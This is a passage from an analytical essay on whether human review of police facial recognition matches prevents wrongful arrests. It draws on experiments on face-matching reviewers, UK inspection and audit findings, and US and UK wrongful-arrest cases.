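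The detective probably deserved some of the blame too. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, a detective can look for an alibi or decline to seek a warrant. Elish's account is a much better fit for an operator who has two photographs and a minute to compare them. Green accepts that operators should bear some responsibility, depending on what their employer could reasonably expect of them. Detroit's later settlement, which restricted line-ups based on a face search, shows that a lawsuit can make the institution change its rules.

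### Ban it or confine it

People who accept these criticisms disagree about what should replace reliance on review. Green concludes that only a ban on police facial recognition would remedy harms like those in Detroit, although he opposes a general ban on government algorithms. By 2021, Fight for the Future and Amnesty International were campaigning for bans, and several American jurisdictions had passed them. According to Statewatch's *UK*, a statement by campaign groups against more police surveillance, San Francisco was the first US city to pass a ban, and Belgium and Luxembourg have outright bans. Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for "immediate stop" to live facial recognition surveillance* records that 31 organisations joined that call in Britain in 2023.

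A ban is simple to enforce because any use breaks it, and it does not depend on the police respecting limits. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argues that forces have introduced facial recognition as a trial and then kept it, and that fixed cameras in Croydon appear set to stay.

The main drawback of a ban is that the police would lose uses of facial recognition that few people object to. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Some of them might have been found anyway, but supporters of a ban have to accept that others might not have been.

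Big Brother Watch told the government that live facial recognition should be prohibited, with the EU's rules as the minimum. In June 2026 it joined other groups in proposing limits that they could accept if the government was going to legislate anyway. Computer Weekly counts 12 signatories, though the copy on Big Brother Watch's website lists 11. Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026) asks Parliament to put these conditions, among others, in the Act itself:

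- The police could use live facial recognition only to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, to find adults suspected of serious offences likely to bring at least four years in prison, or to find certain victims and high-risk missing people.
- A judge or independent authority would have to approve each live deployment, or do so within 24 hours if it was urgent.
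- The police would need reasonable grounds to believe that every suspect or missing person on the watchlist would be at that location.
- Retrospective searches would have the same four-year test, could use only lawfully held custody images, and could take place only after less intrusive methods had failed.

None of the recommendations on live use requires a person to check an alert. For retrospective searches, the groups say only that police should not treat a match as a confirmed identification without additional checks. Their proposals protect people mainly by restricting whom the police may search for and when.

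Such limits would also reduce false alerts by shortening watchlists. Cutting a list from 18,000 images to 180 would reduce false alerts roughly a hundredfold, and few reviewers could screen out that large a share. The police would also find fewer wanted people, but probably not a hundred times fewer, because the shorter list would contain only people they expected to be in the area.

The limits would still need enforcement. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office unlawfully holds millions of custody images, which someone would have to identify and exclude. The joint statement does not require outside approval for retrospective searches, although an oversight body could examine the records afterwards. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the safeguards in the EU's AI Act "at best vague and at worst circumventable". Statewatch later signed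 the joint statement, which includes several safeguards taken from the Act.

Existing law does not impose limits this narrow. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, ruling that the policy's constraints were adequate and lawful. Parliament could still set tighter limits.

### When the match is right

Some critics would object to facial recognition even if it never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch argues that people in Britain should not have to identify themselves to the police unless the police suspect them of something, and that live cameras reverse this by checking everyone. In the group's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Jasleen Chaggar says the technology treats every passer-by "as a suspect by default".

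A reviewer cannot protect people's anonymity when the software is right. If it correctly names someone who attended a protest, a careful reviewer will confirm the match. More accurate software makes this problem worse because it correctly identifies more people.

The police can answer that a live system can't identify a passer-by who is not on its watchlist. That is a fair reply for a short list of wanted people, but it weakens as the database grows. The Home Office consulted on whether police searches should cover passport and driving licence photographs, which would let the police identify almost any clear face in recorded footage. The joint statement would prohibit this.

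Phone-based searches raise a related concern, because an officer chooses whose face to scan. Big Brother Watch found that South Wales Police were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people as white people. Human review of each match would not correct that disparity, which arises before the software returns any result.

### Compared with what?

Witnesses and police officers also misidentify strangers without facial recognition, so a fair test compares software with human review to what the police would otherwise do. To find wanted people in a crowd, they might otherwise use officers with printed photographs, who could not remember thousands of faces. Software with an imperfect reviewer may well do better.

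The comparison is less favourable when the police have a crime image and no suspect. The software can pick out of millions an innocent person who lives far away and whom the police might never have considered otherwise. Without the search, the police might have no suspect at all, which is bad for the victim but better for the person who would have been wrongly accused.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, and to show that people can oversee it before relying on that oversight. He does not propose abolishing human review and letting the algorithm decide alone. Agencies would test the arrangement with members of the public, then with the staff who would use it, and would keep monitoring it once it was in service. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the algorithm could be used. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where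 the city council must approve surveillance technology before a department uses it.

Green would also allow mostly or wholly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. A well-tested speed camera could meet both conditions, so his position is compatible with some automated fines.

The burden of proof is the most useful part of his proposal. The planned British law would require independent tests of the software for bias, but the Home Office did not mention any test of the reviewers when it announced the plans. Passing a test would not guarantee that reviewers check matches well in their daily work, since people may take more care when they know someone is watching.

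Different evidence would bear on each of the critics' claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers cannot do the checking | In normal work, they approve false matches nearly as often as true ones | They reject most false matches and keep most true ones |
| Review makes flawed systems acceptable | Authorities cite reviewers when they keep or expand faulty software | Authorities with reviewers fix or suspend faulty software just as quickly as those without |
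| Blame moves to the operator | After an error, operators face discipline while the threshold and the supplier stay the same | Inquiries also hold managers and suppliers to account |
| Accurate identification harms people by ending anonymity | People avoid protests or clinics where cameras are running | Attendance does not change, and police do not use the images for new purposes |

Attendance figures would not settle the last claim for everyone. In an open letter published by Statewatch (2021), campaign groups argued that turning faces into objects for measurement affects human dignity even if no government uses the results to oppress anyone.

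## Whether reviewers can tell a false match from a true one

Critics of human review say that reviewers cannot do the checking the rules require. Police records are poor evidence on this point, because a force may never learn that an operator confirmed the wrong face or rejected the right one. In an experiment, researchers know which photographs show the same person, so they can count the mistakes.

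### Why false matches are hard to spot

People can easily tell that two photographs show the same friend or relative, even if the photographs look quite different, but they are much worse with strangers. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, report that people often misjudge 10–20% of pairs of unfamiliar faces in tests with good photographs, and more than 30% when the images vary as much as they would in practice. Individual accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to almost perfect, and most people have only a moderate idea of how good they are. In an earlier study, passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people, and individual officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%.

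A face search makes the reviewer's task harder because it picks out the most similar strangers. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a burglar to fool a careful reviewer. An identity parade with eight other people is very unlikely to include such a lookalike. The Police National Database holds 19 million custody photographs. If each showed a different person, about 190 would be of lookalikes, and a good search would put those near the top of its results.

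A threshold reduces the number of strangers who reach the reviewer, but those who remain are the ones most similar to the person sought. Better software also produces fewer false matches, but a person may find the remaining ones harder to recognise as false.

How much a reviewer can add depends on whether people and software confuse the same faces. Carragher and Hancock compared similarity scores from a system developed at the University of Surrey with 383 people's answers. When two photographs showed the same person, people also did worse on the pairs that the software scored as less similar, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). When the photographs showed different people, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.27, so people made only slightly more mistakes on the pairs that the software scored as more similar.

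This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people can catch some of the software's false matches. But the pairs came from a standard test rather than a search of millions of faces, so they probably included few extreme lookalikes.

### Passport officers did no better than students

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists like those a real search produces. They used software from Cognitec, the company that makes the Police National Database's face search algorithm. For each passport applicant, the software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar photographs of other people. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of these with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant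 or say that nobody on the list matched.

In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of the lists when the applicant was an adult, but only 39% when the applicant was a child, probably because children's faces change quickly. The second experiment compared students and members of the public with two groups of passport staff. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists answered correctly |
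|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had been in their jobs for eight years on average and typically checked about 60 candidate lists a day, yet they did no better than people who had never seen such a list. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% between individual staff and had no relationship with length of service. One likely reason experience did not help is that passport officers rarely find out whether they were right.

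Half of the lists did not include the applicant, so someone who always answered "nobody" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, but would never have caught a fraud. A single accuracy figure can therefore be misleading.

The lists without the applicant are the most relevant to wrongful arrests, because anyone a participant picked from them was the wrong person. Carragher and Hancock report that participants correctly rejected only 45% of these lists, so they chose a stranger from more than half of them. Police operators who made this mistake as often would produce many false leads, although an investigating officer might rule them out.

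The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often, which is useful for protecting innocent people. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else did. The study included only seven examiners and could not establish whether their training made them better, since people who are naturally good at comparing faces may be more likely to stay in a job that requires it.

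White and colleagues also found possible evidence that larger databases make the reviewer's task harder. Participants were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52%) than with white ones (48%), although earlier studies found that people make more mistakes with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes. The researchers did not design the experiment to test this, and they offer it only as one possible explanation.

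The test was harder than police work in some ways. The older photograph of an adult applicant was nearly ten years old on average, and an operator investigating a burglary can take longer than 18 seconds. However, the students in the first experiment had no time limit for each list and still got most of them wrong. Police work can also be harder than the test, because operators have to work with CCTV stills and their lists may be longer than eight faces. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which novices and professionals made more errors as the list grew.

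In an official American test, this algorithm put the right person among the top eight candidates in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues suggest halving such figures to estimate how accurate the software and its user would be together, because users get about half the lists wrong.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can err by confirming a false match or rejecting a true one. Psychologists distinguish between how well people can tell true matches from false ones, called sensitivity, and how readily they say "same person" when unsure, called response bias. Suppose three reviewers each check 100 true matches and 100 false ones.

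| Reviewer | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Correct answers | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Strict | 50 | 16 | 67% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Skilled | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 |

If *H* is the share of true matches that the reviewer confirms and *F* is the share of false ones, then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a negative criterion *c* means they lean towards "same person".

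The lenient and strict reviewers are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but the lenient one confirms three times as many false matches. If a manager tells the lenient reviewer to be more careful, that reviewer might become like the strict one, who protects more innocent people but rejects half of the true matches. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, the reviewer needs to become better at telling faces apart, and an instruction alone won't achieve that.

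### A label changes how readily people say "same person"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested which of the two is affected when people see a machine's answer. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and later excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. The labels contained no useful information, because each pair had one label in half the booklets and the opposite in the other half.

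| Label | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but the label clearly moved the criterion. An earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels distract people from the faces, which should have lowered sensitivity. Howard and colleagues concluded that people could still see the differences between the faces but interpreted them in light of the label.

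Police reviewers are mostly in the position of the volunteers who saw the label "same person", because a system reports only the faces it treats as possible matches. That label raised the share of false matches the volunteers confirmed from 19% to 25%. The increase is significant, but they still rejected three-quarters of the false matches, so automation bias in this experiment was much weaker than blind acceptance.

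The labels' influence on reviewers may be stronger in practice. The volunteers did not know how accurate the labels were and had no particular reason to trust them, whereas an officer who has seen hundreds of correct alerts does. The researchers chose difficult pairs, but from much smaller collections than a police database, so real false matches could also be more convincing than those in the study.

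The labels influenced volunteers equally whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than distrusted computers (8%). So under the EU's two-person rule, knowing the first reviewer's answer could push the second towards agreeing, just as a machine's answer would.

### People with software did worse than the software alone

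Software that biases people could still help them. To measure this, Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which members of the public in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces without software, then 84 different pairs of equal difficulty. For the second set, some participants saw the words "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" before they answered. Comparison groups who saw no answers from the software did not improve.

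The researchers based the simulated software on the University of Surrey's system. The real system got every pair right, so they reversed some of its answers to see whether participants would notice the errors. In the first four experiments, they reversed the answers closest to the threshold, where the system was most likely to make a mistake.

| Simulated software | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
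|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only its answer | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Also gives a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Less accurate, and participants do not know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that are easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that are hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Barely better than guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
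| Barely better than guessing, and participants do not know this | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Accurate software made people more accurate in every experiment, but on average they never did as well as the software alone. Most would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. They rejected many of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes.

The result for easy pairs is the most worrying for supporters of review, because catching obvious mistakes is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer. The software made mistakes on pairs that about 89–99% of people judged correctly without help, such as photographs of two people who did not look very alike. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to correct these mistakes and outperform the software, but they did not. Participants judged these pairs less accurately when the software gave the wrong answer than when they had no help.

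The scores do not show that police would make fewer wrongful arrests without reviewers. In the experiments, participants could create a false match by changing a correct "different" to "same." An officer checking a live alert can only confirm or reject it, so the officer cannot create a new false match.

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are false, and the skilled reviewer from the earlier example checks them. The reviewer rejects 42 of the false alerts but also 152 of the 950 true ones. Compared with accepting every alert, the share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 84%, but only eight false matches get through instead of 50. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on whether missing 152 wanted people is worse than stopping 42 others by mistake. The calculation overstates the reviewer's ability to tell false matches from true ones, because real false alerts involve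 lookalikes and seeing an alert encourages the reviewer to agree with it.

When a candidate list has no threshold, however, the operator's choice makes one of the people on it a suspect, so an operator who picks the wrong person helps create the false match.

Participants did no worse with the very inaccurate software than without it. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can partly sense how reliable a system is, even if nobody tells them. The effects of the software's right and wrong answers may also have cancelled out. It was right about half the time, so if people followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, their average score would barely change. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, labels that were right half the time had almost no effect on overall accuracy, even though they clearly influenced individual answers.

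The participants were members of the public who were paid £2.50 to take part online, and their mistakes could not send anyone to prison. Police operators may take the task more seriously, and some have training. But the passport officers also had training and experience, which did not help them much. Of these groups, passport officers are the closest to police operators, though none of the experiments was designed to test police staff.

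### Why people miss rare errors

In most experiments, half of the face pairs show different people. A reviewer checking a reliable system sees false matches much less often, which makes each one easier to miss.

When most matches are true, a reviewer can get more answers right by becoming more lenient. Suppose a skilled reviewer checks 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false. With no bias either way, the reviewer confirms 84% of the true matches and rejects 84% of the false ones, which gives 840 correct answers. If the same reviewer instead confirms a match unless the faces look clearly different, they might confirm 98% of the true matches but reject only 46% of the false ones. That gives about 930 correct answers, but 54 false matches get through instead of 16.

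For someone with this level of sensitivity, that more lenient approach gives the most correct answers. A reviewer who misses rare errors may therefore be trying to be right as often as possible, rather than being lazy or inattentive, although people also tend to miss more as a long task goes on. Being right as often as possible is a poor aim if confirming a false match can lead to an arrest and rejecting a true one only loses a lead.

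Experiments have found that people miss a larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only one in ten was. Other researchers have found the same tendency among professionals.

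Mueller and colleagues then tested whether software helps when mismatches are rare. London residents judged 160 pairs of male faces, whose ethnic mix reflected the city's population. Only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants answered once without help and again after seeing a real face recognition system's result, which was right for every pair. They knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests.

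One group of 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system's help improved both groups' accuracy by similar amounts, but nobody reached the 100% they could have achieved by copying its answers. The second group was more inclined to say that faces matched and made more errors on the mismatched pairs. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the answers participants gave before they saw the system's result.

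The label may not have caused this tendency by itself. A third group of 111 people, who had no software, leaned towards "match" about as much as the group that saw only the label, while the group that saw scores leaned towards it less. The rarity of mismatches could therefore explain most of the tendency, and the scores may have reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because the third group rated every pair for similarity before deciding whether the faces matched.

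Carragher and Hancock had found no significant benefit from showing scores. Two differences in design could explain this. Half of their pairs were mismatches, so their participants had less reason to become lenient. Their participants could also answer only "same" or "different", whereas Mueller and colleagues used a six-point scale that could record smaller changes in confidence. Participants who saw scores in that study changed their confidence a lot when the score was clear and only slightly when it was near the threshold. In both studies, sensitivity was roughly the same with or without scores, so scores may help reviewers decide when to be cautious without making them better at comparing faces.

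Scores could also confuse reviewers in practice, because police systems use varied scales. Mueller and colleagues converted their scores to a scale that is easier to understand, from 0 to 1 with the threshold at 0.5.

The results show how people's habits change when nearly every answer is "match", but not how often people would catch a false match, because the system in this experiment never made a mistake. Nearly all the live alerts officers receive are also true matches. Only about 3% of alerts were wrong in Western Australia's trial, and 0.5% for the Metropolitan Police. If people miss half of the mismatches when one pair in ten is wrong, officers could well miss more than half from the images alone. But officers can then talk to the person, which nobody in these experiments could do.

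Retrospective searches can have the opposite problem. At most one person on a candidate list is the right one, so nearly every face the operator sees is wrong. An operator who gets used to rejecting faces might miss the true match. Passport officers also see very few true matches when they check for fraud. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent, so the officers they tested might miss even more true matches in their daily work than they did in the test.

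### Harder faces and misplaced trust

If reviewers mostly see lookalikes, it matters whether people rely on software more when the faces are hard to tell apart. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested this with 320 people in five European countries. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces from either a normal set or a hard one. Most participants then saw a suggestion from simulated software and could change their answer. Depending on the group, the software was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, or became more or less accurate during the test.

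On the hard pairs, people made more mistakes of their own, wrong suggestions misled them more easily, and they were less able to judge the software's accuracy. Carragher and Hancock similarly found that the software's answers changed people's judgements most on the pairs that people found hardest. This makes sense, because someone who cannot decide between two answers has little reason to reject a suggestion. It also means that people are most likely to defer to the software when a false match involves a close lookalike.

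It is also a reason to doubt that reviewers will notice when a system is unreliable. They have to recognise its mistakes, which is harder when the mistakes look convincing. A force that uses an inaccurate system on blurry images might therefore hear few complaints from its operators.

Only six of the 30 pairs in each set showed different people, so the study is better evidence about difficult true matches than about false ones. It offered participants a small incentive, a 30% bonus for getting more than 24 pairs right. Answering "yes" to every pair would not have earned the bonus, because it would have scored exactly 24.

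A follow-up to Carragher and Hancock's experiments examined trust in the software among 160 people in the United States. The simulated software was 95% accurate, and participants' accuracy rose from 82% on their own to 91% with its help. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the software improved more than the 30 who did not. But on the two pairs the software got wrong, the trusting group averaged only 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for the others. Without the software's answer, both groups averaged about 1.6 correct answers on two such pairs.

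Mueller and colleagues found no relationship between trust and how much people benefited, but they may have measured a different kind of trust from the follow-up. They asked 56 people ten general questions about artificial intelligence after the test. The follow-up asked people, before they used the software, how much they trusted that particular system and how confident they were in themselves. Someone can dislike artificial intelligence in general and still think a particular program compares faces better than they do. The smaller sample would also make a weak relationship harder to detect.

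The follow-up illustrates why average accuracy is a poor way to judge a reviewer. Someone who accepted all of the software's answers would have scored 95%, more than the average participant, but missed both of its mistakes. Fifteen people corrected both mistakes and accepted every correct answer. These fifteen were fairly good at the task without help, and participants who trusted the software more also tended to score higher with it. The faces were easier than the researchers had intended, so fewer people might do this well with the lookalikes that a police search finds.

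## Whether review works in police and shop use

Detectives and officers in the street can check more than photographs, so review could work much better in practice than in the experiments, but only if someone makes those further checks. In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that some investigators did not know they had to make them.

### What British investigators think a match proves

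Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. They looked only at retrospective searches, which they consider valuable when officers use them appropriately.

The inspectors' main concern about wrongful arrests was the second stage of the British procedure, in which an investigating officer looks for corroboration. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they must corroborate a potential match. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches.

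The inspectors visited seven forces and found what they called a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Big Brother Watch describes the same findings more strongly, saying that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate. The visits show that such over-reliance happens, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often.

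The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users at about the same time, with 779 responses. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users responded. If people interested in the technology were more likely to respond, the rest may know even less. Investigators who only receive the results could well be worse informed than the database users surveyed, since most existing guidance and training is for the database's operators.

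A wrong answer in a survey does not show that an officer would arrest somebody on a match alone, because an officer who misunderstands the legal status of a match could still check alibis out of habit. But the Home Office relies on these people to protect the public from false matches, and a third is a large share to be unsure about such a basic rule.

Some errors start with the image a user uploads, before an operator reviews any match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that auditors found users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces. A blurred face is harder for both the software and the operator to match. When an image contains several faces, the software may search for a bystander's face and identify the bystander correctly. An operator who checks only whether the faces match will then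 confirm the result.

### Few forces audit enough searches

Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its search records. LBC reports the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures on how many forces did so, which add up to the 43 forces in England and Wales.

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
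| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that they had met the requirement. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done the audits without reporting them properly.

Even if a small force complied fully, its audits might not reveal much. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 search requests in a year, so they would have to audit ten records at most. If one record in 50 contained a wrongly confirmed match, a random sample of ten would have only about an 18% chance of including one. The auditor would then have to recognise the mistake, which is difficult if they can only compare the same two faces again.

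The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has audited five forces. Its *Facial recognition in policing* describes a "mixed picture" in which most forces had documented a lawful basis but compliance was inconsistent. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who did what. A missing policy makes it harder to tell who was responsible for catching mistakes, though it does not prove that reviewers made any.

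Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database nationally, told LBC that work was already under way on training, oversight and performance monitoring. The inspectors want robust, mandatory training in place by December 2027. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, so they could make about 325,000 more before then.

The inspectors could not tell for certain whether the known bias in the database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To find out, someone would have to trace arrests back to the searches that led to them and work out which matches were false. Forces often lacked the information even to judge how much the searches helped their investigations.

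### Three people whom reviewers failed to clear

Individual cases show more clearly where review fails. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He said he had never been to the city, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours.

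Thames Valley Police say that officers compared the images themselves before the arrest. If so, the check that the rules require took place, and the officers made the same mistake as the software. The distance did not rule Choudhury out, since burglars travel, but it was a good reason to look for evidence linking him to Milton Keynes, such as phone records or a sighting of his car, before arresting him. Either the officers did not look, or what they found should not have persuaded them.

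Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, lost more than five months to a similar mistake. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud, and a face search suggested her name. A detective compared the surveillance images with her driving licence and her social media photographs, and wrote that her features, build and hair appeared to match. US marshals arrested her in July 2025. Her bank records later showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case in December.

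The detective took some care over the review, finding extra photographs and recording his reasons. But the photographs could show only Lipps's appearance, and she looked like the suspect. Her bank records, which cleared her after the arrest, could have cleared her just as easily before it.

In New York, the police obtained a witness identification in addition to their own comparison of faces. A woman had reported in February 2025 that a delivery man exposed himself to her, and a face search returned Trevis Williams as a candidate. She picked him from a photo line-up, and the police held him for more than two days. In August 2025, The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described and that his phone's location put him roughly 12 miles away.

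His height was on record and took no expertise to interpret. It should have counted heavily against the match, but the witness had by then identified him, which made the case look stronger than it was.

### Why a line-up makes a lookalike seem guilty

A line-up normally tests a suspicion that the police formed from other evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper reports a thief with a short beard, and the police suspect a local man because they found the stolen goods in his flat. They show the shopkeeper his photograph alongside those of five other men with short beards. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the thief than the others do, so the shopkeeper has no particular reason to pick him.

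If the police found a theft suspect through a face search, the software selected him from perhaps millions of people because he resembles the thief, while the police chose the other five people in the lineup because they fit a general description. A witness who remembers the thief accurately may then be more likely to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

To illustrate how much this weakens the evidence, suppose the suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

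| How the police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty after she picks him |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to his face | 5% | 75% |
| A face search | 40% | 27% |

In the first case, the witness's choice turns a weak suspicion into a strong one. In the second, it hardly strengthens the suspicion, although the witness may be equally confident and the police file will look much the same. The true figures vary with the witness and the quality of the line-up, but the choice is always weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the offender.

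The police could choose five other lookalikes, perhaps from further down the candidate list. An innocent suspect would then be less likely to stand out, but the witness would have a harder task and would see more innocent people who closely resemble the thief. Her choice can also affect her memory, and she may later recognise the suspect in court partly from studying his photograph in the line-up.

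In the Detroit case that Green discusses, the person who viewed the line-up worked for a security contractor and had seen the theft only on a CCTV recording. Her choice therefore repeated the comparison that the software and the police had already made between the crime footage and the suspect's photograph.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

Campaigners and journalists in the United States keep counts of people police have wrongly arrested after a face search. In the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI*, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) counted at least eight. The number has since grown, with cases such as those of Lipps and Trevis Williams.

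Nobody can calculate an error rate from such a count, because American police do not report nationally how many arrests follow a face search, and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests never became public. Many defendants never learn that a search led the police to them. Some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, and others do not want publicity after the charges are dropped. In most known cases, the person had a good alibi and then found a lawyer or a journalist.

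The count is therefore a minimum. It does not show that wrongful arrests are common, since American police may have run a very large number of searches. The same investigation also found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people the software suggested, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Some of those people may have been guilty. But the police had skipped the step that would probably have protected Lipps, so only an accurate match could keep an innocent person from being arrested.

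### London's live cameras, then and now

Fussey and Murray (2019) observed how officers handled live alerts at six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

Officers judged 16 of the 42 analysed alerts not to be credible and went after the people in the other 26. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the system had matched eight of the 22 correctly and 14 incorrectly, so officers who had looked at the images and decided to act were wrong more often than right.

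The force's figures for 2024–25 are far better.

| | Six trials, 2018–19 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
| Alerts known to be correct | 8 | 2,067 |
| False alerts that officers rejected from the images | Up to 16 | 4 |
| False alerts that got past the image check | At least 14 | 6 |

Most of this improvement must have come from the software and the way the police set it up. If all 16 alerts that officers rejected in the early trials were false, officers caught 16 of the 30 false alerts whose outcome is known, or 53%. In 2024–25 they caught 40%, but that figure is based on only ten false alerts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Still, these figures are no evidence that officers have become better at rejecting false alerts from the images alone.

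This fits the experiments on rare mismatches, because false alerts in London went from making up most of the alerts to one in 200.

The officers' next step matters more to the person they approach. A conversation or an identity document can clear up a false alert within minutes, as it seems to have done in Western Australia. Being stopped by police in public is still unpleasant, and people without documents may find it harder to convince the officers, but the harm is usually much smaller than that of a night in a cell.

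Officers also have to decide what to do when the alert is right. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from 2,067 true alerts, fewer than one for every two. For example, a person may be on a watchlist because of court conditions and turn out to be obeying them. The software can detect that somebody resembles a person on the list, but an officer has to establish whether there is now a reason to arrest them.

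More recent results are hard to find. The force had not published a 2026 annual report by early November, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Statewatch reports that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. At the previous year's rate, that many scans would have led to more than 500 arrests. The lower figure may cover only some deployments or may be wrong, and outsiders cannot easily tell which without a central record.

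A low count of false alerts does not prove that a system is reliable. Essex Police recorded one false match in 383,000 scans, Biometric Update reports, but later suspended its cameras over accuracy and bias risks. A single error is too few to show whether error rates differ between demographic groups.

### When the app outranks the birth certificate

Officers who run a facial recognition search on a phone also have the person in front of them, so they can check the result against the person's documents. Whether they do depends on which their employer tells them to believe, the result or the documents.

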